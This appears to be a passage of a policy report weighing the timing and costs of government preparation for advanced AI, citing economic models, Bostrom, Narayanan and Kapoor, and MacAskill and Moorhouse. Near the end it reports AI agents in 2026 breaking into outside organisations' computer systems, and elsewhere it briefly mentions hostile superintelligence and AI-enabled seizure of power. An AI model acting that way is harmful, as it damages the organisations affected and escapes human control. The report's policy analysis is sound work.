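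The comparison changes again for someone who cares about lives everywhere, because most of the deaths in a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people would be outside the United States. Lowering the chance of that catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives in expectation, at a cost of $80,000 per life. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best global health programmes, such as malaria prevention, save a life for several thousand dollars. On these figures, a donor who wants to save as many people alive today as possible should fund malaria prevention first.

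That objection is serious when philanthropists fund AI preparation, but weaker when governments do. A government that cuts its AI testing budget is unlikely to send the savings to malaria programmes. If it would spend the money on road safety instead, the relevant comparison is with road safety.

The value of preparing for AI relative to other catastrophes depends partly on how fast AI progresses. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median LEAP expert attributes about 67% of the century's catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, but about 30% if it is slow. Someone who expects slow progress therefore has reason to give pandemics and nuclear war higher priority, though the cost of reducing each risk also matters.

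### What would have to be true for the spending to pay

Since nobody knows how well preparation works, an analyst can use break-even analysis, which starts from a programme's cost and works out how much harm it must prevent to pay for itself. Readers can then judge whether the programme could plausibly prevent that much.

In an October 2025 RAND report, Jackson and David Frelinger took this approach to AI, asking what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid, veiligheid* (2026) describes a break-even analysis of a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI, under various assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

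If such a research programme costs $10 billion, it could break even in any of the following ways. The first two rows leave out discounting, and the last uses Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions.

| Harm | Loss if it happens | What the programme must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime in 2031, if AI progress is rapid | $70 billion | Prevent 14% of that year's losses |
| One major accident or attack | $100 billion | Lower its chance by 10 percentage points |
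| A global catastrophe | About $650 trillion in American lives | Lower its chance by 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000 |

How much the programme must achieve depends mostly on which harm it is meant to prevent. Preventing 14% of a year's cybercrime is ambitious for a research programme, but officials could compare losses before and after. Lowering the chance of a major accident by ten percentage points is harder than it sounds, because the median LEAP expert puts the chance of a major harm event by 2035 at about 31%, and the programme would have to remove about a third of that risk. Many of these events would also cost far less than $100 billion.

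To justify its $10 billion cost by preventing catastrophe, the programme has to lower the chance of one by only about 1 in 65,000. The share of the risk it has to eliminate depends on how large the risk is. Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century implies about a 1% chance per decade, in which case the programme has to eliminate only 0.15% of the risk. For someone who puts the chance per decade at 1 in 10,000, it has to eliminate 15%. For someone who thinks the chance is below 1 in 65,000, even a programme that worked perfectly would not pay for itself by preventing catastrophe, and would have to justify its cost by preventing more ordinary harms.

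## The cost of preparing too much or too early

How much harm overpreparing does depends on how a government prepares. It can spend money on capacity, such as laboratories, trained staff and emergency plans, pass binding rules for companies, or restrain the development of AI itself. If it spends $10 billion on research that it turns out not to need, it loses about $10 billion. A law that drives small companies out of business, or a halt to AI development that delays new medicines, can do far more harm without that harm appearing in any budget.

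### Money and talent

Capacity that comes too early is rarely a complete waste. Suppose a testing laboratory costs $100 million a year and opens ten years before anyone needs it, but half of its work is useful in the meantime. The government would have wasted $500 million. To offset that, the laboratory would only have to lower the chance of one $100 billion accident by half a percentage point.

When skilled people are scarce, preparing for AI risks not only costs money in salaries but also takes those people away from other work. A security specialist who spends a year on hypothetical attacks by future AI can't spend that year fixing a hospital's computers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to using AI risk probabilities in policy, argue that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics, and that it would be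 counterproductive to treat bioterrorism as an AI problem and put AI-specific measures first. Restricting access to dangerous materials works whether or not an attacker learned from AI.

That objection applies to some ways of spending the money, not to capacity in general. Jackson argues that the ability to withstand AI accidents could even become a competitive advantage. To illustrate with invented numbers, a country that gains 100 from AI but loses 40 to accidents and disruption ends up behind one that gains 80 and loses 10. Jackson also relies on hypothetical scenarios, but AI agents already cause accidents, so part of the benefit of being able to withstand them doesn't depend on AGI arriving.

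### Rules that come too early

Rules can cost more than capacity because everyone they cover has to comply, year after year. Sarma and colleagues list several possible harms from premature or badly designed rules, including compliance costs that favour large companies over start-ups, barriers to open models and limits on defensive uses of AI. They give no figures for these harms.

Compliance costs would favour large companies. A yearly safety audit costing $2 million would take 40% of the revenue of a company that earns $5 million, but only 0.02% for one that earns $10 billion. A government can exempt small companies, but that would also exempt any that have a dangerous model.

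Rules may also discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. An opponent of a rule can therefore claim that it prevented any number of discoveries, much as a supporter can claim that it slightly reduced the chance of extinction.

Political incentives could make the rules worse than they need to be. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* concedes that governments might write some reasonable rules against misuse, but predicts many costly ones too, because governments have incentives to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense. Even *Radical Optionality*, which argues for building government capacity while keeping options open, accepts that governments have often struggled to regulate new technologies in ways that do more good than harm.

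A rule can also fit the technology badly from the start. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of classifying all AI in hiring or insurance as high-risk. This would cover an insurer that uses AI to decide claims, which has serious consequences, but also one that might use it only to turn scanned forms into text. A law that treats every decision as either fully automated or not would give companies little reason to develop new kinds of human oversight between the two. And if a law makes model developers responsible for every use of their models, they have to prevent problems they can't foresee.

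These are reasons to write flexible rules, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they are not arguments against regulation. Some rules speed up adoption. A US law passed in 2000 made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people trust online transactions. After the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly.

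### Limits on open models and concentrated power

Restricting who can use a technology can hurt the people defending against its misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of programs that search software for security flaws. These programs have been far better at this than unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Attackers could use them too, but defenders had better access to the systems they were testing, and the programs became a core part of computer security.

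US restrictions on encryption are a documented case of going too far. The government feared that encryption would help criminals hide their messages, so it imposed export controls, proposed compulsory backdoors and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed the restrictions. Encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible.

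The comparison with AI is imperfect, because encryption mainly protects information, while an AI model might help someone carry out an attack. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, limiting access could be right even though limiting encryption was wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that a government has to count the defenders who would lose a tool as well as the criminals who would.

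Enforcing such limits would also give the government a lot of power. Narayanan and Kapoor say that openly available models trail the best ones by only a few months. To keep dangerous capabilities out of reach for longer than that, a government would need to license new models, restrict open ones and perhaps control what researchers publish. It could then use those powers for other purposes, and would probably want similar powers over the next technology. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

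A government that does nothing may also leave a few companies with enormous power. Rules that make those companies more open, such as protection for whistleblowers, would spread power more widely than a licensing system would. Rules concentrate power mainly when they let a few officials or companies decide who may have advanced AI.

### False alarms

In February 1976, a new swine flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. Health officials feared a pandemic like that of 1918, and President Gerald Ford launched a programme to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people received the vaccine that autumn, but the pandemic never came. The government stopped the programme in December, after doctors reported cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, among vaccinated people. Researchers later estimated about one extra case for every 100,000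 people vaccinated, or more than 400 cases.

Officials had good reason to take the virus seriously, but they made a harmful mistake by vaccinating people before it had spread beyond the base. Some advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until cases appeared elsewhere. That would still have cost money, but it would have harmed nobody. The argument against a stockpile was that flu might spread faster than clinics could vaccinate people, which seemed to justify acting early. A government preparing for AI faces the same choice between keeping a response ready and using it.

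A false alarm can also make people less likely to believe the next warning. Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) describes two ways this could happen with AI. If a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse another one when it would help. If people ignore calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, they may stop listening to the people who made those calls.

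Nobody has measured this effect for AI, but a rough calculation shows that it could matter. Take the earlier example in which preparation costs 10 and a disaster would cost 1,000. Suppose a later disaster has a 5% chance of happening, a timely response would avert half the loss, and a false alarm now makes that response 20 percentage points less likely. The expected loss from reduced credibility is then 5 (0.2 × 0.05 × 500), half the cost of the preparation. A government can reduce this loss by saying that it is preparing for a possibility, without predicting a date.

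### Faster growth against the risk of extinction

Restraint could do the most harm by delaying the benefits of advanced AI. In 2024, before his work on how much to spend on safety, Jones weighed those benefits against the risk of human extinction. He assumed that AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone, and calculated how much of that risk people should accept.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number, γ (gamma). When someone's consumption doubles, the value of another dollar falls by a factor of 2^γ, so it halves if γ is 1 and falls to an eighth if γ is 3. A higher γ also means that people are more averse to risk.

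| γ | What AI does if it goes well | Largest risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raises growth to 10% | 33% |
| 2 or 3 | Raises growth to 10% | 2% or less |
| 3 | Raises growth to 10% and halves death rates | 25% |

If γ is above 1, the value of extra consumption has an upper limit, so faster growth can't make up for a substantial chance of dying. Jones says that people who already live well need more years to enjoy what they have, rather than a fourth flat-screen TV. The acceptable risk therefore rises again if AI also cures cancer and heart disease.

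The 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a median risk of 5%, which is acceptable in the first and third rows of the table but not in the second. For people who are fairly averse to risk, the case for accepting a 5% risk therefore depends much more on medical cures than on growth. It also depends on AI finding those cures much sooner than ordinary research would.

Jones treats a death from AI as no worse than a death from cancer, so only a person's total chance of dying matters. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths, because it also prevents future generations from existing, should accept less risk than the table allows.

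### When to launch superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure ageing and most disease.

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch goes well, everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy when the risk is below:

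1 − (40 ÷ 1,400) = 97%

That figure depends on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

Delay is a third option, because safety research could make a later launch less dangerous. Waiting another year is worthwhile, roughly, when:

fall in the risk during the year > share of people who die that year × chance that a launch now would succeed

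Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it by about 2 percentage points. Bostrom's figure of 40 years implies that 2.5% of people die each year, and a launch now would have saved 80% of them, so the delay also costs about 2 points. The two sides nearly balance, and the best wait is only eight months. His results for other cases are:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now: 5% | Risk now: 20% | Risk now: 50% | Risk now: 80% |
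|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The falls in risk are proportional, so a 10% fall lowers a 20% risk to 18%. Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety research is neither very fast nor useless. If the research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is useless, there is no reason to wait.

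Two of Bostrom's assumptions make these waits much shorter. One is again the 1,400 years. The other is that 2.5% of people die each year. The real figure is about 0.8%, since 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year in a population of more than 8 billion. Most people alive today are young enough that their deaths are decades away, whereas Bostrom spreads the deaths evenly over time. Changing either assumption on its own, to a life expectancy of 60 years or a death rate of 0.8%, lengthens the eight-month wait to about 11 years. (The second change matters slightly less once we allow for today's population getting older.)

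Bostrom varies other assumptions himself. If people value each year 3% less than the year before, and life after the launch is longer but no better, the best response to a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year changes from launching now to waiting 29 years. If the risk doesn't fall at all, they should never launch. For high risks and slow progress, then, his conclusions depend on how much people value the distant future, although he describes them as robust.

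Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress vary. He assumes that the risk falls fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers could probably learn much more from a finished AGI than from its predecessors. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. After that, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, and 5% or less from then on. He calculates that the best pause before launch is about nine months if the risk today is 20%, and about 16 months if it is 50%.

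In this scenario, if people could also choose when AGI arrives, a 20% risk would justify building it immediately and then pausing for 16 months. Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the assumed rates of progress, which he chose for illustration. If researchers learned little from the finished system, hurrying to build it would bring the danger closer with no gain in safety.

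Testing helps in all eight of his scenarios. In the one just described, if nobody knows the initial risk, tests lengthen the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, they shorten the wait by two years, because good results justify launching sooner. Testing capacity is therefore valuable both to people who want superintelligence quickly and to people who want to delay it, if whoever decides on the launch acts on the results.

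Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. It leaves out future generations, and his earlier work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile for their sake. It also treats the launch date as if one person could set it. A real pause might push development into secret or military projects, or to less cooperative countries. If chips and methods kept improving during the pause, progress could be dangerously sudden when it ended.

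These dangers are greatest for long, government-imposed halts. A developer that is ahead can use its lead to take extra precautions, and voluntary pauses, like those some developers took in 2026, don't require a new enforcement system. But a leading developer can't stop for long without falling behind, and Bostrom estimates that any current lead is only a few months.

### AI as a normal technology

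Jones and Bostrom consider AI that would transform the economy or medicine soon after people build it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades because they think it will spread slowly, as electricity and the internet did. They call AI a "normal" technology in the same sense as those two, so it could still be very important.

Safety concerns slow this process most where mistakes are serious. The company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which made the tool look accurate in tests but couldn't help it detect sepsis before a doctor did.

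Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study that found 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. That share has since grown but is still small.

If they are right, restraint helps less, because society has more time to adapt. It may also do less harm than Bostrom's model implies, because slow adoption would delay many of AI's benefits anyway.

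Slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI. Their defence against attacks is resilience, which means taking steps in advance to limit the damage and recover from it. They would pay people to find and report security flaws, use AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. They also want early warning systems and more technical experts in government. Most of these measures are what advocates of preparation mean by preparing.

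Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions, by contrast, can increase the risk. If a country's safety depends on keeping powerful models away from attackers, one theft or one cheaper training method can defeat the strategy. If a few companies supply everyone, thousands of products may share a flaw that attackers can exploit, just as computer worms in the 2000s exploited the widespread use of Windows. Fewer outside researchers could study the best models, and governments might neglect other defences because they trusted the restrictions.

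The strength of this argument depends on how the government would use the time gained by a restriction. A few months could be very valuable if hospitals and power companies use them to fix their systems, but of little use otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They also admit that American governments have been bad at building resilience, which requires many agencies and organisations to work together. A temporary restriction may therefore be most useful where resilience is furthest behind.

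### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor answered an essay by the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but not about safety. He argues that AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee, which could justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that he doesn't say which restrictions he wants or where they would stop. Their complaint is fair, but a government could address it by setting limits on its restrictions in advance.

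oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, also thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market. But she argues that an effect can arrive gradually at first and still be unlike anything before it. She nevertheless suspects that their policy conclusions may be correct, because an abnormally powerful technology makes it even more important not to slow down one's own defences. So people can reject the idea that AI is normal and still oppose restraint.

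A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws about harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes. The worry about acting on speculation matters little once the harm is happening.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is also a weak argument against early preparation, because they describe what they see as the median outcome and don't attach probabilities to it. Someone could agree with them about the median and still see enough chance of faster change to justify modest preparation, though perhaps not burdensome restrictions.

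They also acknowledge that some of their proposals could backfire. Releasing open models and encouraging competition would help if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

### Where underpreparing costs more

The evidence supports different verdicts for different measures:

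| Measure | What acting too early costs | How the two mistakes compare |
|---|---|---|
| Testing staff, monitoring, and defences against cyberattacks and pandemics | Salaries and upkeep, minus the value of everyday use | Underpreparing usually costs much more |
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Some paperwork and legal costs | Underpreparing probably costs more |
| Licences for new models and limits on open ones | Less competition and research, fewer defensive tools, more concentrated power | Unclear, and acting too early costs more if defenders lose more than attackers |
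| A short pause when tests reveal a serious danger | Months of benefits | Failing to pause probably costs more if the tests are reliable |
| A long halt before any such evidence | Possibly years of medical progress, plus the dangers of enforcement | For people alive today, halting too early may well cost more |

The last conclusion is the least certain, because it would change for someone who gives great weight to future generations, doubts that AI will extend lives, or thinks that catastrophe is very likely. Even on Bostrom's own assumptions, an 80% risk that falls by 10% a year justifies waiting almost 14 years.

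## Whether to act now or wait for evidence

A government that is unsure whether to prepare for advanced AI can put off part of the decision, watch how AI develops and choose later with better information. But the harm may arrive before the government has had time to respond.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the choice between preserving a piece of wild land and developing it. Development cannot be undone, but an owner who preserves the land this year can still build next year, when people will know more about what the wild land is worth. Preserving it has extra value because it keeps both choices open.

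Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later studied a firm that has to decide whether to build a factory without knowing the future price of its product. By waiting, the firm gives up some sales but may avoid building a factory that loses money. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the two analyses are mathematically equivalent. In both:

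value of waiting = expected result of choosing after the news − expected result of the best choice before it

The value of new evidence can't be negative, because people are free to ignore it. But people deciding whether to wait for the evidence have to subtract whatever they would lose in the meantime.

Suppose a law on AI costs 10 to introduce, and this money can't be recovered. The law is equally likely to prevent harm worth 30 or to prevent nothing, and a year of research will show which. Passing it now has an expected net benefit of 5 (0.5 × 30 − 10), which is enough to meet an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if the government waits and passes the law only if the research shows it would prevent the harm, the expected net benefit is 10 (0.5 × (30 − 10)). Waiting is therefore worth 5, because it removes a 50% chance of wasting 10.

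The harm that the law would have prevented during the year counts against waiting. If a useful law would have prevented 4 units of harm in that year, the expected harm from delay is 2 units, and waiting is still better. If it would have prevented 20 units, the expected harm is 10, and the government should act now.

Waiting is worth less if the government can reverse its decision and recover most of the cost. If it could repeal a useless law and recover 8 of the 10, acting too early would waste only 2, and waiting would be worth 1 instead of 5. Waiting would have no value if the research revealed nothing.

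### Delay can be irreversible too

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) considers a government deciding whether to cut pollution. Companies can't recover the money they spend on cleaner equipment, which is a reason to wait, but some pollution stays in the environment for decades, which is a reason to act now. AI policy involves the same tradeoff. A licensing law may outlive its purpose because officials and large companies come to depend on it, but nobody can recall a powerful model once its developer has published it for anyone to download.

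In Pindyck's example, a policy costs $2 billion and has expected benefits of $2.5 billion, so by the usual test the government should adopt it at once. However, in ten years people will learn whether pollution does half as much harm as they now expect or one and a half times as much. Waiting until then saves an expected $1.330 billion in policy costs and adds $1.243 billion in damage, so waiting is slightly better. If the pollution fades by 1% a year instead of 2%, waiting adds $1.492 billion in damage, and the government should act now.

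In Pindyck's model, greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. If pollution might turn out to do either no harm or twice the expected harm, the advantage of waiting grows from $87 million to $506 million, because good news would save more money. After bad news, the government in the model can still adopt the policy in year ten and stop adding to the pollution. But a government that first learns of a dangerous AI capability from a disaster can't prevent that disaster, so uncertainty about AI can still be a reason to prepare early.

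### Adopting a risky technology gradually

People can also adopt a technology slowly and learn about it as they do. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may have very harmful uses. In the paper, if a disaster reveals such uses, some industries that have adopted the technology can't go back to the old one.

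Each year without a disaster makes the technology look safer. Let *μ* be the current probability that it is dangerous, and *λ* the yearly rate at which a disaster would strike if it is. Then:

yearly fall in *μ* ≈ *λ* × *μ* × (1 − *μ*)

Their example starts with a 20% probability that the technology is dangerous (*μ*) and a 5% chance each year that the danger, if it exists, becomes apparent (*λ*), which means an average wait of 20 years. If no danger appears, the probability falls to about 13% after ten years and 8% after 20. An industry should switch to the new technology once its gain from doing so exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it, so industries where misuse would do the least damage switch first.

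In the example, the old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower in the second case partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more, so a few years' delay matters less than avoiding permanent damage. But in industries where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

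Unregulated companies would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. A government could keep it out of the industries where it is most dangerous until the risk has fallen, and let other industries choose freely whether to adopt it.

The 40 and 60 years are only illustrations, because they rest on assumptions nobody has measured. The assumed starting risk is 20%, double a survey estimate of existential risk from AI. Damage is assumed to range from one to five times an industry's output, and half of the industries that adopt the technology are assumed to be unable to go back.

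The model also assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, even if they barely use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that the advice can reverse if harms appear only through use. Suppose an AI brings a benefit of 10 for each year of use, but has a 40% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 30 a year. The first year has an expected loss of 2 (10 − 0.4 × 30). After that year, people know whether the AI is harmful. They stop using it if it is, and gain another 10 in the second year if it isn't. The two years together are therefore worth 4 (−2 + 0.6 × 10), compared with 0 for a society that never tries the AI and so never learns whether it is safe.

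If people can't stop, the second year also has an expected loss of 2, and they shouldn't start. At a lower risk, starting at partial scale can be best. If the chance of harm is 30% and people can't stop, Gans's model implies that they should begin at a little over half of full scale.

Before delaying AI to learn more about its effects, a government should ask how it would get the evidence. Testers can check in a laboratory whether a model helps someone design a pathogen, so holding back its release gives them time to find out. But laboratory tests can't show how AI will affect employment across a whole country. People have to use AI at work to produce that evidence, so delaying ordinary office uses would mostly delay it.

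### When waiting is safe

Even good evidence is useless if it comes too late to act on. Waiting is safe only when:

warning time ≥ time to decide + lead time

Warning time is the period between the evidence that persuades the government and the harm it wants to prevent.

If clear evidence appears two years before AGI, and a network of testing laboratories takes four years to set up, a government that approves the network as soon as the evidence appears will finish it two years after AGI arrives. To finish in time, it has to start two years before the evidence appears.

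Whether it should begin that early depends on a date it doesn't know. The next table compares starting at the end of 2026 with waiting for the evidence. Being ready a year early counts as a loss of 1, and being ready a year late counts as a loss of 3.

| AGI arrives at the end of | Cost of starting now | Cost of waiting for the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0 (ready on time) | 6 (two years late) |
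| 2036 | 6 (six years early) | 6 (two years late) |
| 2046 | 16 (16 years early) | 6 (two years late) |

Starting now is better if AGI arrives before the end of 2036, and waiting is better if it arrives later.

The government could do better than either by splitting the project. Passing the legislation, choosing the sites and hiring the first specialists may take two years. If the government does that work now, it can wait for the evidence before paying for the rest, which would take only two more years. It would then be ready on time in all three rows, without running a full network of laboratories for up to 16 years before it needs them.

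A government may get less than two years' warning. METR found signs of faster progress at Anthropic that didn't show up in publicly released models, so a government that watches only public models may learn of a new capability months after the developer does. Access to unreleased models would give it a longer warning. The government could also act on weaker evidence, which comes sooner but causes more false alarms.

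### The evidence dilemma

In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma between acting too early and waiting too long. This dilemma combines the two kinds of irreversibility. Countries that attended the AI safety summit at Bletchley in Britain commissioned the report series, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition.

The dilemma is hardest for a government that sees only two choices, a permanent law or nothing. An expiry date makes a law harder to entrench, because supporters have to win the argument again to renew it. A government can respond to worrying but inconclusive evidence with a temporary measure, and save permanent ones for when it knows more. Expiry dates don't help with treaties or new agencies, which take years to set up and are hard to make temporary.

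In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue for acting early, because a government that waits until it is certain will be too late. They define an intelligence explosion as a period when AI takes over much of research and produces a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They think this is more likely than not to happen this century and may well begin within ten years.

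They add that many kinds of preparation cost little if they turn out to be unnecessary. That is true of some of their proposals, such as training civil servants to use AI, but less clear for others, such as requiring every model to pass tests before release.

### What people can leave to later AI systems

Another argument for waiting is that future AI will be better than we are at solving most of these problems. If superintelligence turns out to be hostile, no other preparation will matter, and if it is on our side, it can solve the other problems for us. On this view, people should work only on making AI safe.

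MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that waiting makes sense for some problems. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, investing more in searching for drugs by hand has limited value. They also see little need to prepare now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late, though they would like a few people to become experts in it.

Other problems will arise before AI can solve them. For example, a group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. If they succeeded, they would control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

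For some problems that will arise late, the best chance to act comes early. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Better AI may not speed up this work much, because treaties take years to negotiate, officials need time to learn a subject, and the politicians in office when superintelligence arrives may have years of their terms left.

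The United States and China could both gain from agreeing to share the power and resources that follow from superintelligence, but only while nobody knows who will build it first. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% share to a 20% chance of controlling everything, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that it would be very hard to make such promises credible. Mistakes in long-lasting agreements also persist, so a badly written space treaty could do harm for 60 years.

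Their argument suggests leaving a problem for later if AI will be able to help before it arises and no important opportunity disappears in the meantime. Governments can also make that help available sooner. Civil servants who work on sensitive matters often can't use the best AI models, and changing the rules on buying and securing software takes time.

### Sorting policies by how much they depend on the date

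Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how sensitive they are to the arrival date, and match each area of policy to the evidence that should guide it:

| Policy | How it depends on the date | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Technical experts, AI testing, tracking of trends, international forums | Useful whenever AGI arrives | Now |
| Research, computing infrastructure, training of specialists | Useful whenever AGI arrives | Continuously, because stopping and restarting is costly |
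| Security measures | Plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines | When tests show a dangerous capability |
| Help for displaced workers | Waiting assumes that disruption takes years | When jobs or wages change, using systems built in advance |
| Strict safety requirements in the near term | Make sense only if AGI is near | Now if AGI seems near, with regular reassessment |

Experts and testing facilities would be useful even if AGI came from a design unlike today's models. Postponing help for workers is riskier. If AI suddenly automated a large share of mental work, retraining might fail because there would be no comparable jobs to train for.

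A policy that would be useful on every timeline may still not be worth its cost on any of them. The table therefore only identifies promising candidates, and a government would need to compare each policy's cost with its benefits.

Developers have less need to know when powerful AI will arrive if they can put their safety measures in place quickly. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind favours measures it could quickly add to its current way of building models, since powerful AI might arrive soon. However, such measures may not work on AI built in a very different way.

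### Comparing regrets

A government that can't agree on a forecast can compare policies by their regret. Regret is the extra cost of a policy compared with the best available policy in the same circumstances. Costs here include both spending and any harm that the policy fails to prevent. In this invented example, the regret is in brackets:

| Policy | AGI arrives early | AGI arrives late | AGI never arrives | Largest regret |
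|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing until there is a warning | 100 (70) | 20 (2) | 0 (0) | 70 |
| Build core capacity now and the rest after a warning | 45 (15) | 18 (0) | 8 (8) | 15 |
| Build everything now | 30 (0) | 40 (22) | 30 (30) | 30 |

Building core capacity is the best policy only if AGI arrives late, but it is never much worse than the best policy. If a late arrival is twice as likely as no arrival, building core capacity has the lowest expected cost when the chance of early arrival is between about 2% and 59%. People whose forecasts differ by decades could therefore agree on it.

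That agreement depends on how well the core capacity works. In the table, it reduces the loss from an early arrival from 100 to 45. If it reduced that loss only to 90, its maximum regret would be 60, and building everything now would have the smallest maximum regret. A cheap first step is a good compromise only if it prevents a lot of harm by itself.

### Triggers

A government that postpones part of its preparation also has to decide what will make it resume. It could make an if–then commitment, a promise to have a safeguard in place if AI shows a stated capability. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that, apart from the cost of designing and running the tests, such a promise doesn't have to slow AI development until a model meets the condition. It also appeals to people who disagree about when AGI will arrive. Someone who doesn't expect AGI until 2070 can accept a strict commitment because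 they think it won't take effect for decades.

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of developments that should make a government reconsider plans based on advanced AI arriving late: AI completing weeks-long software projects without human help, and AI automating more than half of AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly suggest treating the automation of half of machine learning researchers' work as an agreed sign that an intelligence explosion has begun. They worry that without an agreed sign, each advance may seem too small to cause alarm.

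Waiting for a sign that the explosion has begun leaves too little time for slow preparations. If the automated share of research doubles every year, a government that needs two years to prepare before the share reaches 50% has to start when it is 12.5%, and one that needs four years has to start at about 3%. At that level, a small measurement error could cause a false alarm or hide a real change.

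Sarma and colleagues also doubt that crossing a threshold should automatically trigger a response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that were expected to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, people dispute what crossing one means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Sarma and colleagues would instead use the indicators to guide regular assessments.

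The past milestones are weak evidence against binding commitments, because governments had mostly not promised to act when AI reached them. They are better evidence that a trigger may change little if it leads only to discussion.

A government could instead set a default that officials can override. For example, a test result that indicates danger might delay a model's release by 60 days unless a named official publicly explains why it shouldn't. A false alarm would then delay a release by at most 60 days, and an official would have to take responsibility for ignoring a real warning.

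### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, some developers paused parts of their work after AI agents broke into outside organisations' computer systems. Developers can pause quickly because they control their own systems and don't need a new law. These pauses came too late to prevent the break-ins, but the damage was limited enough for a late response to be useful. That might not be true if the first clear warning were an engineered pandemic.

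Pausing development also doesn't by itself create the missing capacity. A government can use a pause to build laboratories or train staff, but only if the pause lasts long enough.

In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "an extra year or two". In the earlier example, two extra years would extend the warning from two years to four, which is just long enough to build the testing network if the government began as soon as the warning came. With only one extra year, the network would be finished a year late.

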